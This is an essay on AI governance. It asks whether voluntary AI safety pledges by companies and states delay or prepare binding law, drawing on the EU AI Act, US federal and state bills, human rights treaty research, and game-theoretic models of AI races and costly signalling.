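A voluntary pledge that could delay binding rules can also help prepare them. Companies or officials learn which parts of a standard are workable by trying to apply it, and critics quote the text against anyone who ignores it. Firms that have already paid to comply may want their competitors to bear the same cost, and legislators can copy wording that the industry has called reasonable.

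The best evidence on whether critics can use an insincere promise comes from human rights treaties, many of which governments have ratified and then broken. Unlike pledges, treaties are law, but most human rights treaties are so weakly enforced that a government may give up little by ratifying one.

Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) compared 166 countries over nearly forty years in five areas: genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified treaties generally had better records than those that had not. But once Hathaway allowed for other differences between countries, ratification often went with worse practices than expected. She suggested that governments receive credit for ratifying whether or not they change their conduct, and that this credit may relieve the pressure on them to change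 it, which would be displacement by states rather than companies.

Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui found a similar pattern with human rights treaties in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), which examined state repression from 1976 to 1999. Governments often ratified treaties for show, and some became more repressive afterwards. But governments whose citizens had more links to international civil society organisations treated people better. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui called this the "paradox of empty promises". Ratification alone did not restrain governments, but the treaties gave legitimacy to norms that campaigners could use against those governments.

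Later researchers challenged the pessimistic half of this. Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks (2003) objected that Hathaway had treated ratification as the moment when a treaty should start to work, although a government may change its conduct before ratifying or long afterwards. They also warned that countries that open up to scrutiny may look worse because outsiders can record more abuses. Christopher Fariss (2014) estimated how the standards of human rights monitors had changed and concluded that they had become stricter, so equally repressive governments received worse scores in later years. After he corrected for this, ratification of the UN Convention against Torture was associated with better treatment of citizens.

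Eric Neumayer (2005) found that ratifying human rights treaties helped more in countries with stronger democracy or civil society. Without either, ratification had no effect or was associated with more abuse. Beth Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), traced how treaties work through domestic politics. They can put an issue on the national agenda, give lawyers something to cite in court, and encourage people to organise to claim a recognised right. She found the greatest benefits in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies, because people in stable democracies usually have less need of a treaty and those in harsh autocracies have little chance to use one.

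A government's promise can have legal consequences for its leaders years later. Augusto Pinochet's military government in Chile ratified the torture convention in 1988. Ten years later, British police arrested him in London at the request of a Spanish judge. In 1999 Britain's highest court held that a former head of state had no immunity for torture committed after Chile, Spain and Britain had all joined the convention, so his own government's ratification had helped remove his protection. The British government sent him home on health grounds in 2000, so he did not stand trial in Spain.

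Campaigners will find AI pledges harder to use than the torture convention. The convention defines torture and obliges its members to prosecute or extradite suspects, whereas most AI pledges define little and give courts no role. Torture victims also know they were tortured, while someone wrongly refused a job by an algorithm may never learn that an algorithm was involved.

### From guidelines to the AI Act

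The EU's ethics guidelines of April 2019 are the clearest AI case of a nonbinding text that later became law. That July, Ursula von der Leyen, then a candidate for president of the European Commission, promised to propose AI legislation within 100 days of taking office. She took office in December. The Commission published a White Paper in February 2020 and a draft law in April 2021, more than a year after her deadline. Governments and the European Parliament agreed on a text in December 2023, and the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, over five years after the guidelines.

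The guidelines listed seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness, good data governance and transparency. When the Commission proposed the law, it explained that it had derived the minimum requirements for high-risk systems from the guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. It used that trial to argue that companies could comply. Wagner had inferred in 2018 that the guidelines would become law only after enough people had publicly broken them, but the Commission did not wait for that.

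Other requirements stayed non-binding. The Act leaves the environmental part of "societal and environmental well-being", also one of the seven, mostly to voluntary codes of conduct for systems outside the high-risk category. The Act does ban some social scoring, although none of the seven requirements included such a ban and companies had defeated a prohibition in the guidelines. The ban came from the group's later recommendations and from continued pressure by campaigners and legislators.

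The evidence that the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines delayed the AI Act is weak. The guidelines gave the Commission something to publish when it had no bill, but that Commission was about to leave office, and EU laws are slow even without an ethics phase. The General Data Protection Regulation took more than four years from proposal to adoption, a year longer than the AI Act. The strongest evidence of delay is the EU's postponement of most high-risk duties after 2024, which late technical standards explain better than the ethics guidelines do.

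### From pledges to an order and back

The United States moved from pledges to rules much faster. On 21 July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test their systems internally and externally before release, to share information about risks and to protect the files containing their most advanced models. Eight more companies joined in September. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make part of this compulsory. Developers had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and share the results of their safety tests.

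By January 2024 the government was collecting reports. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to require them quarterly. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending the compulsory stage after less than fifteen months.

The companies had said that their pledges would last until regulations on the same subjects took effect, so in principle the pledges still applied after the order meant to make them binding had ended. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues later scored sixteen companies on their public disclosures in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. On protecting model files, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. The scores may understate some firms' conduct, since a company could protect its files well but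 disclose little about it. But they show that two years after the pledges, outsiders could not verify whether the companies had kept many of their promises.

The White House accord, another set of voluntary promises, came twenty months after the revocation. It added a role for outside evaluators, but no duty to report to the government. Five of its six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI) had also signed up in 2023, and xAI was the only newcomer. So far, those five companies have gone from voluntary pledges to an order and back to voluntary pledges.

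### Company frameworks and California's SB 53

California's law grew out of voluntary promises by AI companies. Anthropic published the first framework for handling dangerous capabilities in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Meanwhile, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to keep the ability to shut them down, hire outside auditors and face legal action for certain harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law based on a model's size could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

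Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report emphasized transparency. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, another Wiener bill. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which the leading companies had already promised to do. Anthropic endorsed the bill, though it had pressed for changes to SB 1047.

The frameworks probably both delayed binding rules in California and prepared them. Companies that already had frameworks could argue against SB 1047 that they were managing the risk themselves, and the same documents made SB 53 easy to write and hard to oppose. SB 53 is less demanding than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. Under SB 53, a company still writes its own framework and cannot quietly ignore it, but it may weaken the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

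Utah's legislators had the same company frameworks to draw on, but their bill failed. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes HB 286, a bill by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. It used California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, and it would have required public safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. Fiefia still went on to beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote.

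Federal legislators could also undo California's law. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. Broadband Breakfast reported that one section would bar states from imposing duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, although according to a summary Trahan issued on 19 November, the bill would let more protective state laws stand. If the bar survived and the federal duties were weak, another binding rule, rather than a voluntary pledge, would have displaced California's.

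### The bill blocked on the day of the accord

On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would require safety testing before companies release new AI models. Warner had introduced the bill with two other Democrats, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). He sought unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if one senator objects. Warner's office said that Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026).

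The coincidence invites the conclusion that the accord killed the bill, but the dates don't support it. Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) had released the text of a different bill on testing models before release in July, and a separate effort by both parties rose and fell within September:

- On 10 September, senators from both parties were preparing to introduce a safety bill as early as the following week (Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).
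- By 14 September, a draft included a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).
- On 16 September, the chance of action before the November elections was "essentially shut", as Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, put it.
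- By 17 September, the Senate had blocked the Republican John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, for which he too had sought unanimous consent (Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)).
- Early on 29 September, before the signing, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks between the parties had stalled.

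Warner had planned to seek passage on 24 September, five days before the accord (Belmore (2026), in *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). The signing therefore cannot have caused the stall, though senators who expected some agreement between Trump and the companies may have felt less urgency. It is also hard to infer from one objection how a majority would have voted. Warner had good reason to expect an objection, and a senator loses almost nothing by making a request that is likely to fail, so the attempt is weak evidence of both his commitment and Cruz's opposition.

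Some opponents were open to legislation. The White House had issued an AI legislative framework in March. Sen. Mark Warner thought it took some steps in the right direction but said it "lacks significant substance" (Warner's office, *Warner Statement on the White House's AI Legislative Framework*, 2026). In November Cruz told reporters he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). Trump's objection is broader. He has resisted anything that might hinder an industry he considers vital to global competition and the stock market (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

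After the objection, Warner promised to keep pushing, but the Senate recessed for the campaign. On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework under which independent auditors would verify that developers met federal safeguards before releasing the most dangerous models (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). The accord also includes outside auditors, but the companies choose them and set the terms.

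The elections on 3 November changed the prospects for binding rules more than the accord had. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). If the accord was meant to calm the public, it did not calm these voters, though the question combined AI safety with complaints about data centres and electricity bills. Malhotra and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the accord would have placated people less than an industry-wide pledge, because Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

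Warner's bill had not become law by early December. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so he will have to introduce it again after 3 January 2027 unless the Senate acts first. With 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. Crowell & Moring saw openings for agreement between the parties but considered the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Democrats also disagree about who should write it. Some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their committees' jurisdictions, Lau and colleagues reported.

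### When a pledge hardens

Binding rules followed voluntary pledges in the European, federal and Californian cases, so pledges do not always keep law away. This does not prove that the pledges brought about the rules. Public alarm can produce both pledges and laws, and ChatGPT's release in November 2022 did much to prompt both. It preceded the White House pledges and the first company frameworks, and it pushed European legislators to add rules on general-purpose models that the 2021 draft had lacked. The three cases are also well known partly because rules followed. A fair test would have to compare them with pledges that no binding rule followed, but nobody keeps a list of those.

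The Commission's president had publicly promised a law, and the Commission alone could propose one, whereas a single objection stopped Warner's bill. The kind of rule mattered as well as the speed. Biden's executive order came three months after the pledges and lasted less than fifteen months, while the AI Act took five years and has so far survived, with amendments.

Precisely worded pledges also help prepare binding rules. Legislators in Brussels and Sacramento could copy requirements that companies had already tried to meet. The firms that had tried hardest then had a reason to support the law, because their rivals would have to catch up. But a law that the leading companies welcome may require little of them.

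An older European pledge shows the value of a numerical target and a deadline. In 1998 Europe's carmakers promised the Commission that new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. The Commission monitored their progress and announced in 2007 that it would legislate because they were falling short. The average in 2008 was about 154 grams, and binding limits became law in 2009. The pledge probably delayed regulation for most of a decade, but its failure was so easy to measure that the companies had few arguments left against binding limits. In Seoul, governments also set a date for proposing risk thresholds, but no official was ready to propose a law when they missed it.

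A pledge can also give outsiders something to ask about. In August 2026, Warner and four Democratic colleagues pressed the administration on unanswered questions about its voluntary review of new models (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They could ask about the scheme's standards because Trump had signed an order creating it. Congress could likewise ask each of the accord's signatories to name its auditor and the date of its first audit. If a company had no answer, legislators would have a better argument for a mandatory audit than the accord's wording gives them.

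## Where does the comparison with companies fail?

Legislators who doubt a company's pledge can ask it to name its auditor. A government's sincerity is harder to test, because each of the four parts of the charge against companies changes when the accused is a state. A state also fears what a rival state will do if it holds back, a motive that companies can only partly claim.

### Who made the claim?

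A chief executive can usually make a whole company act on a promise, or at least dismiss the people who won't. A state is made up of many agencies with their own legal powers, budgets and staff. A foreign ministry can sincerely endorse a declaration on responsible AI that the defence ministry did not help draft and does not intend to follow. A critic who accuses "the state" of hypocrisy should therefore be able to name someone with authority over both the promise and the conduct. In the American executive branch that is often the president, who directs both the Commerce Department and the Pentagon, but not Congress.

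International law treats the act of any state body as an act of the state. A breach by the army counts against the whole country, whatever the diplomats intended. This rule is sensible for deciding who must make amends, but it does not help determine what each part of the state intended.

Companies and governments both change leaders, but a new chief executive inherits the firm's contracts, whereas a state's leaders cannot bind their successors, or even their own later selves, to a peaceful policy, as Jervis (1978) observed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this to the question of how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. Standard models of signalling assume that a state's intentions stay fixed, but elections replace the people who hold those intentions, and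 power may corrupt those who remain. A promise that looks hollow after a change of government may therefore have been sincere at the time.

### Who is listening?

Companies mostly want to reassure their customers, investors or regulators. A government speaks to voters, allies and rivals at once, and a sentence that pleases one group may alarm another. In the Shenzhen speech in which he rejected global regulation of AI, Trump also called the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that people had to manage carefully (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). An investor would find this encouraging, while a Chinese general might correctly conclude that the Americans did not intend to slow down.

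It is hard to call Trump's position washing. A company that wants to avoid a safety law has good reason to praise safety, because its customers would mind if it did not, but a president whose voters distrust international bodies can gain by openly refusing the rule.

Rivals also judge a government by things other than its own statements. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. An American company's product launch can therefore undo the effect of a careful promise Washington has made about its own conduct.

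Companies and political leaders also face different punishments for dishonesty. Customers can leave a company that lied to them, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to gain. Foreign governments could punish the leader, but they might have little power to do so if the broken promise had already made the United States far stronger than their own countries.

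### Who could impose a rule?

Ethics-washing involves preventing a rule that someone else could impose. A legislature can impose rules on a company, but Jervis starts from the premise that no institution above states can make and enforce international law.

Court rulings are easier to enforce against some states than others. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day until it obeyed an earlier order to suspend a disciplinary chamber for judges. Poland did not pay, so the European Commission deducted the money from its EU funds. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

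The charge of ethics-washing can therefore fit some government conduct even though there is no world regulator. A president can offer a voluntary accord to head off a bill in Congress, which is close to what critics say companies do. A state can also endorse principles to avoid a treaty. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014, under a consensus procedure that lets any one of them block an agreement. A government that praised human control there while blocking every binding text would resemble a company that publishes a code of ethics and lobbies against a law. But the charge doesn't fit a powerful state that keeps its military AI outside any proposed treaty and whose legislature has no bill on the subject, because that state isn't avoiding a rule, though it may be acting badly.

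### What can outsiders see?

Regulators, courts and former employees can often uncover a company's trade secrets, but a state can imprison people who reveal its secrets. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly built an enormous programme to make them. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed dozens of people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other governments could not inspect the laboratories during the twenty years before Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

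Secrecy can also hide good conduct. An army might test an autonomous weapon, decide it was too unreliable to use, and tell nobody because it wanted its enemies to believe the weapon worked. Outsiders therefore can't conclude much from finding no evidence of restraint.

Even visible conduct may not show a gap between what a state promises and what it does, because the law often allows states to depart from their ordinary duties. The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments suspend some rights in a "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". Britain used this power after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. It had openly accepted the clause that gave it this power, so it had not exactly broken its promise. In 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the detentions were disproportionate and discriminated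 against foreigners. Courts can limit the use of such clauses if they can examine what a government does under them, but few courts can do that for military AI.

### The security dilemma

A state that accepts no outside limits, hides its military work and speeds up its AI programme, while insisting that it would rather not, appears to be safety-washing. Jervis's article explains how a sincere state could end up doing the same things.

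Jervis defined the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer make other states less safe. Private citizens rarely face this problem, since someone who puts bars on the windows and avoids dark streets alarms only criminals. Britain, by contrast, needed a large navy to protect its shipping, and the same navy could raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, complained that the threat ran only one way. A superior German fleet would open Britain to conquest, while no British naval victory would bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that the German fleet was aimed at Britain, but thought the British overlooked the threat their own navy posed to German trade and colonies.

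Jervis argued that the security dilemma eases when defending is easier than attacking, and when outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The second condition is hard to meet with AI, because tests that help a water utility repair its network also help anyone planning to attack one. It is unclear whether AI favours attack or defence overall, and the answer may differ between, say, computer networks and drones.

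### A game between two states

A simple game shows how an honest state can be driven to race. Two states each decide whether to restrain their AI programmes or race ahead, and neither sees the other's decision in time to respond. The numbers are invented and show how much each outcome is worth to the state choosing between the rows. The other state faces the same choice.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
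|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 2 |

Two rival states do best if both hold back, because each then has time to make its systems safe. A state that races alone gains a lead, but it also has accidents and frightens its rival. It does worse if both race, and if it holds back alone, it is left vulnerable to its rival. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit.

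Let *q* be the state's estimate of the chance that its rival will restrain itself. On average,

value of restraining = 4*q*

value of racing = 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*

Restraint has the higher expected payoff only if 4*q* is greater than 2 + *q*, which means *q* must exceed two thirds. A state that sees a 60% chance that its rival will hold back expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it races. If its rival thinks the same way, each gets 2, when both could have had 4 by holding back.

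A government might be certain that its rival is peaceful and still expect the rival to race, because the rival is not certain that the government is peaceful. Jervis noticed that voicing such doubts makes matters worse, since a hunter in a stag hunt who says he suspects the others gives them a reason to suspect him.

If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, and the other payoffs stay the same, the state would most like to get ahead while its rival holds back. The value of racing becomes 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 3*q*, and restraint would be the better choice only if *q* were greater than 2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the state races whatever it expects its rival to do. If both states have these payoffs, they are in the better-known prisoner's dilemma.

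An outsider would have great trouble telling these two states apart, because both race when trust is low. Both can also truthfully say that they would prefer everyone holding back to everyone racing, since each gets 4 from the first outcome and 2 from the second. The insincere state lies only when it says that it would hold back if its rival did, and nobody can test that claim while the rival is racing. Speeding up an AI programme is therefore weak evidence of bad faith unless the state had good reason to expect its rival to hold back.

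### What moves the threshold?

In general, the honest state needs *q* to be greater than

(*P* − *S*) / [(*P* − *S*) + (*R* − *T*)]

where *R* is the value of mutual restraint, *T* of racing alone, *P* of mutual racing and *S* of restraining alone. Jervis thought that fear of being exploited, meaning a low *S*, drove the dilemma most strongly. If restraining alone were worth 1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall from two thirds to one half. A state that can afford to be cheated can wait and see what its rival does.

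Before building the hydrogen bomb, Americans argued about whether they needed a crash programme. Opponents believed the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought catastrophe would be "all but certain" if the Soviets got the bomb first. In AI, a country whose laboratories are comfortably ahead has less excuse for racing than one that is level or behind.

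The trust a state needs before it restrains itself also depends on how dangerous it thinks the technology is. If mutual racing were worth only 1, the threshold would again be one half. If it were worth 0, as bad as being left behind, an honest state would restrain itself given any chance that its rival would. A government that privately thinks the accident risk is small will therefore race more readily.

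Researchers disagree about which of these games describes AI. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a "trust dilemma", which has the same structure as the stag hunt. Because such a race is so dangerous, each state would rather cooperate as long as the other does, and the difficulty is establishing enough confidence. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues for the prisoner's dilemma. Each state there maximises

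its own capability − ψ × its rival's capability

where ψ measures the strength of the rivalry. Work on safety slows a state down, so a state that pauses alone loses ground and every state cuts safety to the minimum. But that formula has no term for an AI disaster. A state that cared only about capability would skimp on safety even if ψ were zero and it had no rival at all. The argument is better understood as a claim about attention, namely that governments treat domination by a rival as immediate and loss of control over AI as something for later. That may well describe many governments, but it describes a bias that better information could correct.

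The size of the danger can determine whether an unsafe race leaves both sides worse off. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development earns more in every round. If nothing goes wrong, two players who are always unsafe average 68, against 59 for two who are always safe, so neither has reason to regret the race. Once constant unsafe play carries more than about a 13% chance of losing everything, its average falls below 59 and both players would have done better by being safe, though unsafe play remains tempting in each round. A government that sincerely puts the risk at 5% and one that puts it at 30% would therefore disagree about whether there is a problem to solve.

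*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes a "safe loss" among its outcomes, in which the rival wins but the losing state remains safe. A safe loss is easy to imagine between Britain and France, but between China and the United States it depends on what each thinks the other would do after winning. Jervis made a similar point about ideology, arguing that losing to a state with similar values does less harm.

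### Moves that would tell them apart

If both kinds of state might say the same things and race, an outsider can't tell them apart without one of Fearon's costly signals, here meant to reassure a rival rather than threaten it. Andrew Kydd worked out when such signals succeed in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out his model and tests it in a laboratory.

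The game has two rounds, a first step and then the main decision. Either kind of state gets 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if only it cooperates. The honest state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from cheating a partner who cooperates. For the insincere state, those two values are reversed. Payoffs in the first step are a fraction of those in the main decision.

Suppose that each state puts the chance that its rival is honest at only 20%. Suppose also that an honest rival will take a cooperative first step as proof of good faith and cooperate in the main decision. The average results over both rounds are then:

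| Size of first step, relative to the main decision | Honest state cooperates | Honest state refuses | Insincere state cooperates | Insincere state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

An insincere state will also take a small first step, because doing so risks little and sets up a bigger betrayal, so a small step doesn't show that a state is sincere. If the step is as large as the main decision, even an honest state won't risk it. Only a medium-sized step distinguishes the two. With 20% trust, it has to be worth between 40% and 67% of the main decision, and at lower levels of trust the steps must be smaller and the range narrower. Kydd concluded that honest states can always find such a step "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

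That conclusion depends on the payoffs. In the earlier race, the insincere state gains 5 by cheating and the honest one gains 4 from mutual restraint. With those numbers, once trust falls below two sevenths (about 29%), the gain from deception is too large for a first step of any size to distinguish the two states. Rivals who think superintelligence would bring permanent dominance may be in this position.

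People also don't behave exactly as the model predicts. In Yoder and Haynes's experiments, middling stakes worked best, as Kydd predicted, but the effect was much smaller than he predicted. Pairs of honest players still often failed to cooperate, and low initial trust made reassurance considerably harder. The players were laboratory subjects with modest stakes, while a cabinet has more time and better advice but also more to lose, so the experiments are weak evidence about how far governments would trust each other.

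Some recent diplomacy looks too minor to show which governments are sincere about AI safety. Before the Shenzhen meeting, the consultant George Chen suggested that Washington and Beijing might start with farm trade because it was relatively easy and could build trust (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). China may buy more soybeans as a result, but a government planning to race on AI would buy them too. Such a government could also agree to the leaders' understanding about human control of military AI, since nobody can check it.

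A moderate step for AI would have to hurt a state that planned to break out later. Such a step might be letting a rival's inspectors into one large data centre, or giving up one class of autonomous weapon under inspection. The best precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850, and each country's inspectors visited the other's sites. *Accepting Vulnerability in the making of the INF Treaty* argues that accepting verification was itself an act of trust, because it exposed each side to the other. A government needs some trust before it will let inspectors in, even though verification is often described as the alternative to trust.

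Patell and Guest are less hopeful about signals from a country that might gain a decisive advantage through AI. Spending money up front to show good faith would not work, because an aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from calming its rivals until it is ready. They see more promise in costs that a state recovers only by behaving well. It could, for example, place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its promise. But it is hard to find an escrow large enough to matter to a country that expects to dominate the world. Rivals would also need to be sure that the country had no hidden AI systems, which might mean tracking much of its computing power. The task is easier if rivals doubt that such dominance is possible, because a modest increase in their trust in the country may then be enough to keep them from attacking.

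### Do governments invent the threat?

A critic could accept all this but object that the honest state in the game is unrealistic, because governments have reasons to exaggerate their rivals' hostility. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* argues that domestic politics often encourages leaders to promote distrust of a foreign enemy to justify their rule or policies. During the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned that the United States was falling behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles. The US Air Force, which would operate any new missiles, had produced some of the highest estimates of Soviet strength. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was well ahead, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

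The objection is a good reason not to take a government's account of its rivals at face value, but it doesn't show that the fear is false. Kennedy seems to have believed in the missile gap when he spoke of it. Jervis pointed out that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are. An exaggerated threat can also become a real one, because the rival responds to the missiles built to counter it.

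A government's attitude to inspections can help distinguish an honest state from an insincere one, because only the honest state benefits from learning that its rival is holding back. In the earlier game, an honest state that puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 50% races and expects 2.5. If it could learn its rival's choice beforehand through an inspection, it would restrain itself half the time and race the other half, raising its expected payoff to 3. The insincere state, which gets 5 from racing alone, would race whatever the inspectors found, so the information is worth nothing to it. A real government would also want inspectors for the military secrets they might bring home, so proposing inspections is better evidence of honesty when the government is willing to receive inspectors as well.

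Jervis found another sign in a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. W. G. Nicholson, who wrote it, compared what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, and he found that building was best for Britain. He left out the option of neither country building, which would have saved a good deal of money and left both no worse off. The omission does not prove dishonesty, since Nicholson may not have thought of that option. But a government that has never asked its officials how mutual restraint on AI would work has weak grounds for saying that its rivals have made such restraint impossible.

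### When companies plead competition

Part of the comparison holds, because companies say much the same about their own rivals. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. It told reporters that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

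Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its longer explanation. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company could not manage some of the strictest safeguards alone, such as protecting its models from the most capable foreign spies, a standard that the research organisation RAND had called "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the pledge and quietly defined the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, and it deserves some credit for not doing so. The old policy had also led it to add safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025.

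Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, states the competitive argument more fully. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic separates what it will do regardless from what it recommends for the whole industry, and promises to follow the recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The honest state in the game behaves the same way. However, an insincere company could make the same promise. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", and it gave up the pledge before the pledge had required it to pause.

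When a company says competition keeps it from slowing down, its excuse differs from a state's mainly because a government could make the company's domestic rivals slow down too. Anthropic asks for something like this in its policy, which says it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the leading developers. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) found that races purely between companies tend to emerge when governments give companies broad autonomy and ignore the risks. A company that cites competition can therefore show good faith by supporting a law that would bind it and its rivals, and it loses the excuse if it lobbies against such a law. States have no legislature above them, so they have to agree on limits among themselves.

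Companies and states also stand to lose different things. A company that restrains itself alone may go bankrupt, and then its investors lose their money and its engineers find other jobs. A state may, at worst, be conquered or subjugated, with no equivalent of a bankruptcy court. But companies fail far more often than states do. Jervis quoted Adam Smith's remark that "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation", and a large country can usually survive being second in a technology for a few years. The state's plea therefore concerns a graver but less likely danger, and how much weight it deserves depends on how long the state would remain second.

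Competing companies that agree to slow down together risk prosecution under antitrust law, while states are free to sign arms control treaties. For companies, the obstacle may be a law that their own government could amend if it had the votes.

The two pleas are hard to tell apart when companies cite foreign rivals that their government cannot regulate. The Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes American laboratories warning of the dangers of downloadable Chinese models just as those models were undercutting them on price. A Mozilla report estimated that the leading closed American models were just over four months ahead of their downloadable competitors. Kristy Loke of King's College London thinks the companies have both "some safety concerns" and "some commercial anxiety". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against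 monopolies, thinks many of their views are genuine but fears the companies could form a "safety cartel".

Governments can also use a foreign rival to excuse a race among their own companies. Congress cannot make Chinese laboratories test their models before release, but it could require every American laboratory to do so, and none would lose ground to another American one. The security dilemma explains a government's reluctance only to the extent that such a rule would slow the whole country enough to benefit a foreign rival. A government that invokes China against a domestic safety rule should be able to say roughly how large its lead is and how much the rule would reduce it.
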